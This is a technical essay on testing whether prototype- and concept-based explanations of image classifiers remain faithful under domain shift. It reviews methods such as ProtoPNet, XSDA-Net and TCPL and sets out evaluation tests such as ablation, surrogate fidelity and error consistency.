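# Testing whether part-based explanations of image classifiers are faithful across domains

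## What a part-based explanation claims, and what happens when the images change

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "motorcycle" or "clay-coloured sparrow". A part-based explanation attributes that choice to parts of the object, such as the motorcycle's wheel and seat. It usually shows a box around the wheel in the new image, next to similar wheels from the classifier's training images.

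Part-based explanations imply more when a classifier is used on unfamiliar images. Engineers often train a classifier on images with plentiful labels (the source domain), such as computer renderings, and then use it on a different kind of image (the target domain), such as photographs. An explanation that shows a photographed wheel beside a rendered one implies that the same part supports the decision in both. Whether it does depends on what the classifier computes, which the resemblance between the two wheels doesn't show.

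### From an image to a class score

Convolutional neural networks slide small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and each layer summarises the previous one more coarsely. The result is a grid of feature vectors, one list of numbers for each region of the image. The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A cell nominally corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its vector can depend on pixels well outside that square because the filters are stacked. In an ordinary classifier, further layers turn the grid into one score per class, and the vectors have no labels showing what they represent.

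ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is Chen and colleagues' attempt to put a readable step between the grid and the score. For each class the network stores ten part prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as those in the grid. Given a new image, it computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 cells and converts every distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

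Here ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. An exact match scores log(1/ε), the maximum, and the similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. For each class, it multiplies these values by class-specific weights and adds up the products to get the class score. The softmax function then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.

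Suppose a motorcycle class has just three prototypes, for a wheel, a frame and a seat. A new image has similarities of 3, 2 and 1 to them, and every weight is 1, so the motorcycle score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The logarithm compresses differences in distance. Ignoring ε, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.05, 0.16 and 0.58, so the seat's squared distance is about eleven times the wheel's, but the seat still contributes a sixth of the score. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype from the head of that species and 4.392 against one from its wing.

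Training has three stages. The first tunes the filters and the prototypes together by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error. The error includes a term that pulls at least one cell of every training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and another that pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the weights stay fixed at 1 between a class and its own prototypes and at −0.5 between a class and the prototypes of other classes.

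The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class. Only this step justifies showing a picture in the explanation, because the wheel prototype is now the vector of one patch in one training image. Finally, the training procedure refits the weights with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero, so the score depends mostly on what an image resembles and little on what it does not.

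Projection could change the classifier's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that it does not if the prototypes move only slightly and the two leading classes are far enough apart in score. The guarantee is loose, since with ten prototypes per class their theorem requires a gap of nearly 14 points even in the best case. In practice, the whole design loses little accuracy. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on birds than the same network without prototypes, and with two of the six it was more accurate.

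To show the user a match, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image and draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5% of values.

The main strength of the design is that the similarities listed in the explanation are the terms of the sum that decides the class. But this applies only to the arithmetic after the grid. The network trains on class labels alone, and a person supplies the word "wheel" after looking at the patches. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on models of this type, lists as an open problem that a match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture produced it.

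### Concepts extracted after training

The other family of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for concepts inside it, usually as directions in the space of its feature vectors. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with examples of a concept chosen by a person, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their feature vectors. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". They then measure the concept's result for the zebra class as the share of zebra images whose zebra score would rise if their features moved a tiny step in that direction. Since any random set of pictures also yields a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose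 results do not differ reliably from one half.

Later methods find the directions without a person naming them first. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe a progression from clustering, where each cluster of similar patches becomes a concept, to matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. Fel and colleagues' *CRAFT* (2022) uses factorisation. It stacks the feature vectors of many image patches into a matrix A and approximates A by a product UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. The columns of W form a bank of concept directions, and each row of U records how much of every concept one patch contains. The non-negative entries mean that concepts can add up but not cancel, which favours concepts that resemble parts. For a new image, the method keeps the bank fixed and solves only for the coefficients.

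A sparse autoencoder reaches a similar decomposition with a small neural network. Its encoder turns a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), recent work has used the technique on vision models to recover concepts including object parts and textures. *ConceptScope* (2025) also uses it to locate concepts, computing a concept's strength in each patch and displaying the result as a coarse mask over the image. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), directions for natural concepts may lie close to one another, and an encoder working in a single pass has trouble distinguishing them. This weakness matters for parts that tend to occur together.

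The motorcycle example also applies to this family, but the 3, 2 and 1 become coefficients of the wheel, frame and seat concepts, and the weights come from a separate estimate of how much each concept matters to the class. Neither set of numbers has to appear in the classifier's own computation.

### When the images change

Classifiers can fail badly on images that people find no harder to recognise than the training images. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, measured this with computer renderings and photographs of the same twelve kinds of object. After training on renderings, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, correctly classified 99.9% of held-out renderings but 28.1% of photographs. A copy trained on labelled photographs classified 87.3% of photographs correctly. For photographs of motorcycles, the two networks scored 27.6% and 90.9%. This kind of difference between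 the images a classifier is trained on and the images it is used on is called domain shift.

Domain adaptation is training that makes a classifier from the source domain work on the target domain. In the common "unsupervised" setting the engineer has labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and wants few errors on the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proposed one of the best-known methods, DANN, on the strength of an earlier theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Stripped of the terms that depend on sample size, the theorem reads:

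target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence measures how well a classifier could tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, β, is at least as large as the lowest combined error that any single available classifier can achieve on the two domains. If the features of the two domains are indistinguishable, the divergence is zero, and low error on the source implies low error on the target, provided that β is small.

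DANN pursues this with a feature extractor that feeds two other components. A label predictor learns the object classes from the source images, and a domain classifier learns to tell source features from target features. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. As a result, the domain classifier learns to identify the domain while the extractor learns features that make this harder. Ideally, the final features still separate motorcycles from buses but can no longer be used to tell whether an image was a rendering or a photograph.

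This training reduces the source error and the divergence, but it does not control β, which nobody can measure without target labels. This is a problem for part-based explanations because the overall feature distributions of the two domains can match perfectly even when rendered wheels occupy the same region of feature space as photographed headlamps. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) raises a similar concern about classes, warning that alignment that ignores categories may produce features poorly suited to classification when there are many categories. Results from VisDA are consistent with this concern. DAN, an adaptation method that matches average features across domains, raised accuracy on photographed motorcycles from 27.6% to 72.1% but lowered accuracy on photographed cars from 52.2% to 31.9%.

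If classes can be mismatched even when the domains align well overall, parts can be too, and the class labels would not reveal it. High accuracy does not rule this out either. The best entry that Peng and colleagues list from the 2017 VisDA challenge reached 92.8% on a second set of target images, close to the 93.4% of a strong network trained on labelled images from that set. That accuracy does not show which parts of the motorcycles the classifier relied on.

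Four datasets recur in this research, including Office-Home, DomainNet and VisDA. Venkateswara and colleagues assembled Office-Home from public websites, and researchers usually report results on all twelve ordered pairs of its four domains. The pairs differ greatly in difficulty. In the original experiments, DANN scored 64.7% going from everyday photographs to product pictures and 30.5% going from product pictures to art. DomainNet is much larger. To build it, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, searched the web for category and style together ("aeroplane painting"), had 20 annotators spend some 2,500 hours removing outliers, and then added drawings from the online game Quick, Draw!. VisDA takes its source images from 1,907 three-dimensional models under varied angles and lighting. It includes plain grey versions of the textured models,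 which leaves many of the rendered wheels without surface detail.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. In *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) provide 15 part locations, 312 yes-or-no attributes and a box around the bird for each photograph. They also warn that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which most vision networks are first trained, including the one in ProtoPNet, so the network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

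| Dataset | Images | Categories | Domains | Part locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | about 15,500 | 65 | art, clipart, product pictures, everyday photographs | none |
| DomainNet | 569,010 | 345 | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | none |
| VisDA (classification) | 280,157 | 12 | renderings, photographs, video frames | none |
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 | photographs only | 15 per image |

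The last two columns show that no collection has both several domains and marked part locations. The one that marks the parts has a single domain.

### Looking right and being right

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Discussions of explanation often merge the two. When people judge an explanation by eye, they assess its plausibility, but the question here is whether it is faithful. The paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to images.

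Each property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing ties them to the decisions. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences, presumably because people will trust it when they shouldn't. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Chen and colleagues found that some ProtoPNet prototypes correspond to background, and they describe a way to prune them. Before pruning, an explanation that cites a patch of road as evidence for "motorcycle" would seem wrong to most people, but it could describe exactly how the model computed the score.

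Concepts extracted after training can cause the same confusion. An analyst usually interprets a concept by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, and labels it "wheel" if they all show wheels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a visually coherent set of examples may not establish that the feature has any causal influence on what the model does. For example, a network can contain an excellent wheel detector whose output has no effect on the motorcycle score.

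### Three claims in one picture

In *Visualizing Transferred Knowledge*, Xiao, Ding and Liu (2023) apply prototypes to networks that have undergone domain adaptation. Their explanations take the form "This target image part looks like that source sample part", on the ground that both parts share the same meaning. Their method is one of several that pair parts across domains. A user who sees such a pair, for example a boxed wheel in a photograph next to a boxed wheel in a rendering, takes in three claims, and any of them can be false while the other two are true.

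*Reliance* is the claim that the model's decision depends on the concept. In ProtoPNet, the wheel's 3 is a term in the class score, so reliance on the prototype holds by construction. It is no longer guaranteed when researchers fit prototypes or concepts to a trained network, because the sum of 6 is then part of their reconstruction, and the network may compute its "motorcycle" score differently. One test uses a simple function, called a surrogate, to compute the output from the explanation alone and compares the result with the model's output. Another test, ablation, removes the wheel concept and checks whether the score falls, here from 6 to 3. Either test has to cover both domains, since a concept that matters for renderings may matter much less for photographs.

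*Location* is the claim that the evidence came from the highlighted region. The box is derived from an enlarged 7 by 7 map, and the vector in the winning cell can depend on pixels far outside that cell, so a box around the front wheel may mark a response that depends on the handlebars above. There is evidence that displayed regions do mislead in this way. A test of location has to change pixels inside and outside the box and measure how the similarity changes. Removing the concept from the feature vectors would show how much the concept matters, but not where in the image it came from.

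*Alignment* is the claim that the concept picks out the same part in both domains. Suppose that in the photograph the highest wheel similarity comes from a round headlamp. The similarity is still 3, the score is still 6, and the prediction is still correct. Reliance holds because the prototype contributed half the score, and location holds if the box sits on the headlamp and the response arose there. But the explanation has paired a wheel with a headlamp. Measuring the model's outputs would not reveal this error, because the outputs are the same either way. Detecting it requires part annotations in both domains or people who inspect the pairs. Office-Home, DomainNet and VisDA do not include part annotations.

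## How methods pair parts between a source and a target domain

Without part annotations, researchers need another way to pair a rendered wheel with a photographed one. The four main designs, which date from 2022 to 2024, use class labels and distances in the network's feature space. Three train the network to bring features from the two domains closer together, which imposes a correspondence. The fourth leaves a trained network unchanged and looks for patches whose features are already close, to find any existing correspondence. If training rewarded small distances, a small distance between two patches is weak evidence that they show the same part.

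### Separate prototypes for each domain

Kamakshi and Krishnan (2022), in *Explainable Supervised Domain Adaptation*, built a network called XSDA-Net for cases where labelled target images are scarce but do exist. It takes labelled images from both domains. For each class it learns one set of prototypes from the source images and a separate set from the target images, and it pairs source with target prototypes by nearest distance. For a new image, the network mixes the distances to the two members of a pair:

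mixed distance = 0.5 × distance to source prototype + 0.5 × distance to target prototype

A small mixed distance counts as evidence for the class. The method outputs a class label and similar-looking regions from source and target training images, so the user sees, for example, a wheel in the new image next to a rendered wheel and a photographed one.

Mixing the two distances can hide which domain's prototype a patch matches better. For example, a wheel in a new photograph might be at a distance of 0.1 from the target prototype and 0.7 from the source prototype. Its mixed distance is 0.4, the same as for a patch at 0.4 from both. The wheel matches the target prototype far better, yet the explanation shows the rendered wheel from the source just as prominently. To know what the network carried over from the source, a user would need to see the two distances separately.

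Training also includes an alignment loss, which pulls source and target prototypes towards each other. It acts on all prototypes of the same class and ignores which part each one represents, so it pulls a rendered wheel towards a photographed seat as well as towards a photographed wheel. A little algebra shows the effect. Suppose a class has M source prototypes s₁, …, s_M with average s̄ and M target prototypes t₁, …, t_M with average t̄. If the loss adds up the squared distances over all source–target pairs, the total splits into three terms:

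Σᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − tⱼ‖² = M·Σᵢ‖sᵢ − s̄‖² + M·Σⱼ‖tⱼ − t̄‖² + M²·‖s̄ − t̄‖²

Only the last term measures the gap between the domains. The other two measure how much the prototypes differ within each domain, so minimizing a loss of this form also makes the prototypes for a wheel and a seat more similar. Other terms in the training objective can counteract this, but the alignment loss does not encourage the network to match wheels with wheels.

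XSDA-Net therefore enforces closeness at the class level, and the nearest-distance rule then selects pairs. Whether those pairs show the same part depends on how much the parts still differ from one another.

Because the class labels apply to whole images, a prototype could also represent background, as some of ProtoPNet's do. In images of ducks, two patches of water from different domains could form a close pair without showing any part of the bird.

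Kamakshi and Krishnan's paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2022. They had withdrawn their preprint four days after posting it, noting that they planned an extension. The dblp bibliography page for the first author, Vidhya Kamakshi, listed no extension as of January 2026.

### Prototypes fitted to a finished model

Xiao and colleagues start from a network already adapted to the target domain, mainly with DANN, and freeze its feature extractor and classifier. They add a prototype layer like ProtoPNet's, with ten prototypes per category, and a second classifier that computes class scores from similarities to the prototypes. Both domains share one set of prototypes. The inputs are labelled source images, unlabelled target images and the frozen network's predictions for both.

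The error that trains the prototypes has four terms:

error = calibration + 0.8 × clustering + 10 × separation + γ × fidelity

ProtoPNet's clustering term draws patches towards prototypes of their own class, and its separation term pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. Here, both distance terms use only source images.

In both domains, calibration compares the prototype classifier's prediction with the label the frozen network assigned. Xiao and colleagues use this label even when it is wrong, because they want to explain the network's decisions.

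The frozen network and the prototype classifier can choose the same class but assign different probabilities. For example, the network might give three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the prototype classifier gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The fidelity term sums the absolute differences, here 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, and averages these sums over the target images. Its weight γ is 100 for Office-Home and 10 for a 126-category subset of DomainNet.

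Every ten passes through the training data, the method repeats ProtoPNet's projection step on source images only and refits the last layer. A prototype is therefore always a source patch. The method finds the target half of the pair only when the user asks for an explanation. It compares the prototype with every cell of a target image from the same category and draws a box around the most similar region.

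The method therefore discovers the correspondence between parts, since the error has no term that favors placing a photographed wheel near a rendered wheel, and the features are fixed at this stage. However, DANN has already trained those features to make the two domains hard to tell apart, and both calibration and fidelity use target images to adjust the prototypes. The part-level correspondence that the method discovers is thus a result of training that aligned the domains as a whole.

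The search for a target patch also cannot return "no match". Some region of every image has the highest similarity, so every prototype gets a box in every target image, even when the part is missing. In Xiao and colleagues' example of moving from product pictures to clipart, the model classified 98.90% of source flowers and 88.89% of target flowers correctly. The three flower prototypes displayed look like green stems and petals, and they match similar regions in the clipart.

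For sinks, the model scored 100% on the source and 2.38% on the target. Two sink prototypes, apparently the edge and the hose, matched some similar regions in the clipart but also some background. A third matched almost entirely irrelevant areas. Since the model assigned nearly all clipart sinks to other categories, most of the boxes around these matches mark the best available evidence for a class that the model did not predict.

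The mismatched sinks count in the method's favour, because showing bad pairs is more useful for diagnosis than hiding them. But Xiao and colleagues chose two categories with very different accuracies and judged only a few patches by eye. These examples don't establish how often a correct prediction comes with a mismatched part, and a user who trusts the prediction has little reason to look for one. They also measure how closely the prototypes reproduce the frozen network's predictions and what happens when prototypes are removed, but neither measurement identifies the part inside a box.

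### Shared prototypes trained with guessed labels

In *Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Gao, Ma and Xu (2023) train a network and its prototypes together, in a design called TCPL. Unlike fitting prototypes to a frozen network, this can improve the network's predictions. The target images have no labels, so TCPL trains on the network's own predictions for them, known as pseudo-labels, using only those that pass a set of checks.

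The network first computes a grid of feature vectors and then pools it at several sizes, which lets a prototype match a small detail or a larger region. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, which both domains share. The score for a prototype is its highest dot product with any cell at any scale, and the final layer turns these scores into class scores. The training error is:

error = classification + 0.88 × discrimination + 0.0001 × disentangling

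The classification term uses true labels for source images and pseudo-labels for the accepted target images. Disentangling, like the penalty in ProtoPNet's last stage, shrinks the weights that connect a prototype to other classes. The term that shapes the prototypes is discrimination:

discrimination = exp(r̃ₛ + η·r̃ₜ) / exp(rₛ + η·rₜ)

Here r is the similarity between images and the prototypes of their own class, r̃ is their similarity to the prototypes of other classes, and the subscripts stand for source and target. η is the weight of the target domain and equals 1 in all the experiments. The ratio falls when images move closer to the prototypes of their own class or further from the others.

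The formula for r in the 2023 preprint is probably misprinted. It uses the lowest similarity between any patch of an image and any prototype of its class. ProtoPNet uses the smallest distance, which corresponds to the highest similarity. Gao and colleagues also say they want each image to have some patch close to at least one prototype of its class, which requires a maximum.

Using the maximum or the minimum changes what the network learns. Suppose the highest similarity in a photograph of a motorcycle is 0.9, between a wheel and the wheel prototype, and the lowest is −0.1, between a patch of sky and the seat prototype. With a maximum, r is 0.9 and training strengthens the match between the wheel and its prototype. With the printed minimum, r is −0.1 and training moves the sky patch towards the seat prototype. The same problem affects r̃, where the minimum would push away the least similar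 prototype from another class and ignore the one most likely to cause confusion. Gao and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2024. Anyone who implements the method from the preprint should check which version they are using.

To choose pseudo-labels, the procedure makes several altered copies of each target image and applies three criteria:

- The network's confidence in its prediction for the copies must exceed 0.97.
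- More than half of the copies must get the same predicted class as the original.
- For more than half of the copies, the most similar prototype must agree with the original.

The prototype criterion comes closest to checking parts, but its formula is weaker than its description. Gao and colleagues write that the copies must have the same most similar prototype as the original. The formula only requires the copies' most similar prototypes to belong to the predicted class. An image would pass if half of its copies matched the wheel prototype and the other half matched the seat prototype, because both prototypes belong to "motorcycle".

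On Office-Home, the three criteria together raised average accuracy from 70.99% without pseudo-labels to 74.32%. Confidence alone gave 72.77%. The prototype criterion alone gave 65.11%, nearly six points lower than using no pseudo-labels. Agreement on prototypes is therefore a poor guide to the right class on its own, and it is unlikely to be a better guide to the right part.

From the 120th of 250 training passes, the procedure starts to replace each prototype with the most similar patch of its class. Unlike in Xiao and colleagues' method, the patch can come from either domain. A motorcycle prototype may therefore be a patch of a photograph that the network predicted to show a motorcycle. If the photograph really shows a bicycle, its wheel can become a motorcycle prototype. The resulting pair of wheels would look right even though the predicted label was wrong.

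TCPL pairs parts by using the same prototype for both domains. Training pulls source patches and pseudo-labelled target patches towards one vector, and the explanation then presents the regions that respond to that vector as the same concept. Again, only class labels and pseudo-labels guide the pairing. If the motorcycle patch nearest to the wheel prototype is a photographed headlamp, training will pull the headlamp even closer to that prototype.

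Gao and colleagues show pairs for several VisDA classes, including the fuselage and tail of an aeroplane, the wheel and seat of a motorcycle, and the wheel and window of a truck. They observe that the same prototype has the same meaning in renderings and photographs. For example, one prototype for "aeroplane" falls on the fuselage in both. They also show how parts contribute to the score for "horse" in one image, where the leg's similarity of 4.30 to its prototype is multiplied by a weight of 0.95 to add 4.09 points. The three contributions shown total 11.98 of the 38.584 points, so more than two-thirds of the score comes from prototypes that aren't shown.

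These pictures are the paper's only evidence about what the prototypes mean. Its ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, all measure classification accuracy. For example, removing the two prototype losses lowered accuracy on Office-Home from 74.32% to 73.44%, a modest drop that still left it above the best earlier method in the comparison, at 73.00%. These accuracies don't show what share of the prototypes land on the same part in both domains, and neither do the pictures, since the paper doesn't report how they were chosen.

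### Concepts that describe the whole image

*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) represents each image as a single list of concept values, whereas the networks above compare individual patches. In the reported results, there are as many concepts as classes and each concept is one number, so a VisDA image becomes a list of 12 numbers and an Office-Home image a list of 65. The method trains on many source images and fewer target images. It sorts the target images by class, so it needs labels for them.

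An encoder F computes the concept values for an image x, and a second network H computes how relevant each concept is. A small network A combines the two. Another small network, T, predicts the class from the concept values alone, which favours concepts that are useful for the decision. For the object datasets, the prediction is:

prediction = 0.8 × A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + 0.2 × T(F(x))

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each concept value by its relevance score. A decoder also rebuilds an approximation of the image from the concept values, which helps prevent the encoder from discarding too much information. A penalty keeps most of the concept values small.

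Two further losses are meant to make the concepts work in both domains. A contrastive loss takes altered copies of an image and makes their concept values more alike, while pushing them away from the values for other images. This encourages concepts that survive changes in appearance. The other loss, called grounding, uses a reference list for each class c, which the training procedure updates after every step:

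C_c ← μ × (average F(x) over sampled source images of class c) + (1 − μ) × (average F(x) over sampled target images of class c)

A higher μ moves the reference closer to the source domain. Grounding then penalises the squared difference between an image's concept values and the reference for its class. *Transferrable Prototypical Networks for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Pan, 2019) had earlier applied a similar idea to whole classes rather than parts. Its training reduced the distances between class prototypes computed from source images, from pseudo-labelled target images and from both together.

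The design by Sinha and colleagues imposes correspondence more directly than the others, because grounding acts on each concept separately. It moves concept 6 towards the same value in photographs and renderings of the same class. The grounding loss reaches zero only when every motorcycle in both domains has identical concept values. If a concept stood for the seat, its value would still move towards the usual one for motorcycles in a photograph where the rider hides the seat. The agreement between domains would come from the label "motorcycle", not from anything visible in the image.

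The other losses keep the concepts from simply copying the class labels. Sinha and colleagues show the training images that best represent a concept in each domain, and some concepts span several classes. One VisDA concept covers things with wings, mostly aeroplanes but also some oddly shaped cars. In Office-Home, one concept covers round faces, including alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and another covers the flat screens of televisions and monitors. The visual themes are recognisable, but the images have no boxes marking the wing or the clock face, so a reader has to guess which region the network responded to. The images are therefore only weak evidence that the concepts align across domains, and they don't show where in an image a concept is located.

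The accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of grounding on meaning either. On VisDA's shift from renderings to photographs, the model scored 49.2% without grounding or contrastive training, 49.5% with grounding alone and 53.4% with both. Most of the gain came with the contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of single images and does not directly match the domains. Sinha and colleagues also report how much the concepts of images from the same class overlap, but their training rewards that kind of similarity too.

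Some explanations do not pair parts at all. *Explaining Cross-Domain Recognition with Interpretable Deep Classifier* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) explains a prediction for a target image by showing the most similar whole source images. For each category, the classifier stores the features of selected source images, each with a learned score for how well it represents the category. It takes the stored images nearest to the target image, multiplies each similarity by the stored image's score and averages the products. The user learns which source images supported the decision, and the explanation does not depend on a box in one image corresponding to a box in another. However, a photograph could match a rendered motorcycle because of its wheels, its outline or its background, and the explanation does not show which.

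More recent work has moved toward named concepts. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to these designs, uses adversarial training to align human-understandable concepts across domains rather than pairing unnamed parts found by the network.

### When closeness counts as evidence

| Design | Labels for target images | What training brings together | How a displayed pair arises |
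|---|---|---|---|
| XSDA-Net | yes, but few | all source and target prototypes of a class | nearest distance |
| Xiao and colleagues | none | whole domains, before the prototypes exist | a source patch, then a search of the target image |
| TCPL | guessed by the network | patches from both domains and the shared prototypes of their class | responses to the same prototype |
| Sinha and colleagues | yes, but few | concept values of all images in a class | high values for the same concept |

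If a rendered wheel and a photographed wheel have nearly the same vector in feature space, later layers of the network receive similar inputs from the two patches. But measuring this closeness is not enough to test whether paired patches show the same part, because training can also give similar vectors to patches that show different parts.

A small distance between paired parts is evidence of a good pair only if it is more common among pairs that show the same part than among pairs that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training brings 95% of all displayed pairs within some small distance, whether or not they show the same part. A small distance then gives no information about whether a pair is good. Now suppose that in a frozen network, 80% of pairs that show the same part fall within that distance, but only 20% of the others do. A small distance would then multiply the odds that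 a pair is good by four. A network trained to align parts could still produce excellent pairs, but the distance it was trained to reduce can't be used to confirm them.

Measuring the distance on new images is a better test, but it doesn't remove the problem. It shows that the alignment carries over to images outside the training set. If the network has learned to map motorcycle headlamps and wheels to similar vectors, it will probably do so for new motorcycles too.

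XSDA-Net's alignment loss pulls all prototypes of a class together without favouring particular pairs, so the absolute distances between them mean little, but the order of those distances could still be informative. A researcher could measure how often the target prototype nearest to a source prototype shows the same part. If a class had ten distinct parts with one prototype each in both domains, random pairing would be right one time in ten, and the network would have to do clearly better. Someone would have to label the parts, because the distances don't show which pairs are correct.

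A similar test for TCPL is to check where a shared prototype responds in target images whose parts people have marked. For Sinha and colleagues' model, a researcher could cover the seat in a photograph of a motorcycle and see whether the value of the supposed seat concept falls. If it stays the same, the concept is tracking the class. Xiao and colleagues' frozen features make distances more informative from the start, but their search always returns a best match, so it needs a comparison too. A researcher could search target images that lack the part, such as photographs of boats when the part is a motorcycle's wheel, and check that the best similarity is clearly lower.

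## Checking that the explanation reproduces the model's outputs

One can check whether an explanation accounts for the model's prediction before asking whether two patches show the same part. Suppose the explanation lists how strongly the wheel, frame and seat concepts respond to an image, and how important each concept is to the class "motorcycle". If those numbers fully account for the decision, a user should be able to calculate the model's scores from them alone.

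Kumar and Ahuja base their definition of faithfulness on this idea. Write φ(X) for the model's output on an image X and E(X) for the explanation. A surrogate s computes an output from the explanation alone, and d measures the distance between two outputs:

faithfulness error = average of d(φ(X), s(E(X))) over all images X

An error of zero means the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every image. Kumar and Ahuja write the average as an integral over all possible inputs, which researchers approximate with a set of test images.

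Terminology varies. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 references for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's and classifies the test as "fidelity". *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits concept-based explanations, also uses "fidelity" for a surrogate's fit, but keeps "faithfulness" for the link between an explanation and the model's behaviour when the input is perturbed. The distinction is useful because systems can give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found language models with similar predictions and internal representations that differed sharply in what caused those predictions. A small error is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, although a large one is strong evidence against it.

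### Equal accuracy is weak evidence

The prototype classifier of Xiao and colleagues is a surrogate in this sense. They compare its accuracy on target images with that of the DANN network it explains. Over the twelve Office-Home tasks, the prototype classifier averages 62.99% and DANN 63.20%. They report the average gap as 0.17 points in the text and 0.21 in the table, while the twelve pairs of accuracies give about 0.22, but these differences are too small to matter. The gap on any single task is at most 0.71 points.

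The match is looser on the 126-category subset of DomainNet, where the prototype classifier averages 54.00% and the network it imitates averages 58.24%. The prototype classifier does worse on all twelve tasks, by between 1.62 points (paintings to clipart) and 6.23 points (sketches to paintings). Xiao and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset makes the network harder to imitate. But they also gave the fidelity term a tenth of the weight it had on Office-Home, so the effect of the dataset can't be separated from the effect of the lower weight.

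The fidelity term helps. Without it, the prototype classifier's accuracy on Office-Home moved further from DANN's on every task, by 3.1% on average according to Xiao and colleagues. They also explained a stronger network, adapted with the methods MCC and NWD combined, for which the average gap was 0.23%.

All these figures compare each classifier with the true labels, not with the other classifier. Suppose DANN and the prototype classifier each classify 60 of 100 photographs correctly but never get the same photograph wrong. Then each alone is right on 40 photographs and both are right on the remaining 20, so they agree on only 20% of the photographs despite having the same accuracy.

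More generally, for classifiers with accuracies a and b that add up to at least 1, agreement can be anywhere from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. On the Office-Home task from product pictures to clipart, DANN scored 54.73% and the prototype classifier 54.02%, so their agreement could be anywhere from 8.75% to 99.29%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, since both classifiers use the same frozen features and one was trained to copy the other, but the accuracies add little evidence for this.

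On three of the Office-Home tasks, the prototype classifier was slightly more accurate than DANN. The higher accuracy is a defect in an explanation, because a perfect copy of DANN would make the same mistakes.

Research on knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy a "teacher", shows that accuracy and agreement can diverge. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so that an exact copy was possible. A small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher over 99% of the time when it had enough training examples. A larger network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreed with its teacher far less often. As the researchers added generated images to this student's training data, it agreed with its teacher more often but classified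 fewer test images correctly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

The obvious remedy is to count, image by image, how often the surrogate and the model predict the same label. Even this number needs a baseline, because two accurate classifiers will often agree without either copying the other. Two independent classifiers with 60% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

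κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 90% of images, κ is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.79. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the fixed share of responses that one classifier copies from the other, assuming it otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which is too lenient for an explanation, but the same formula works on the predicted labels.

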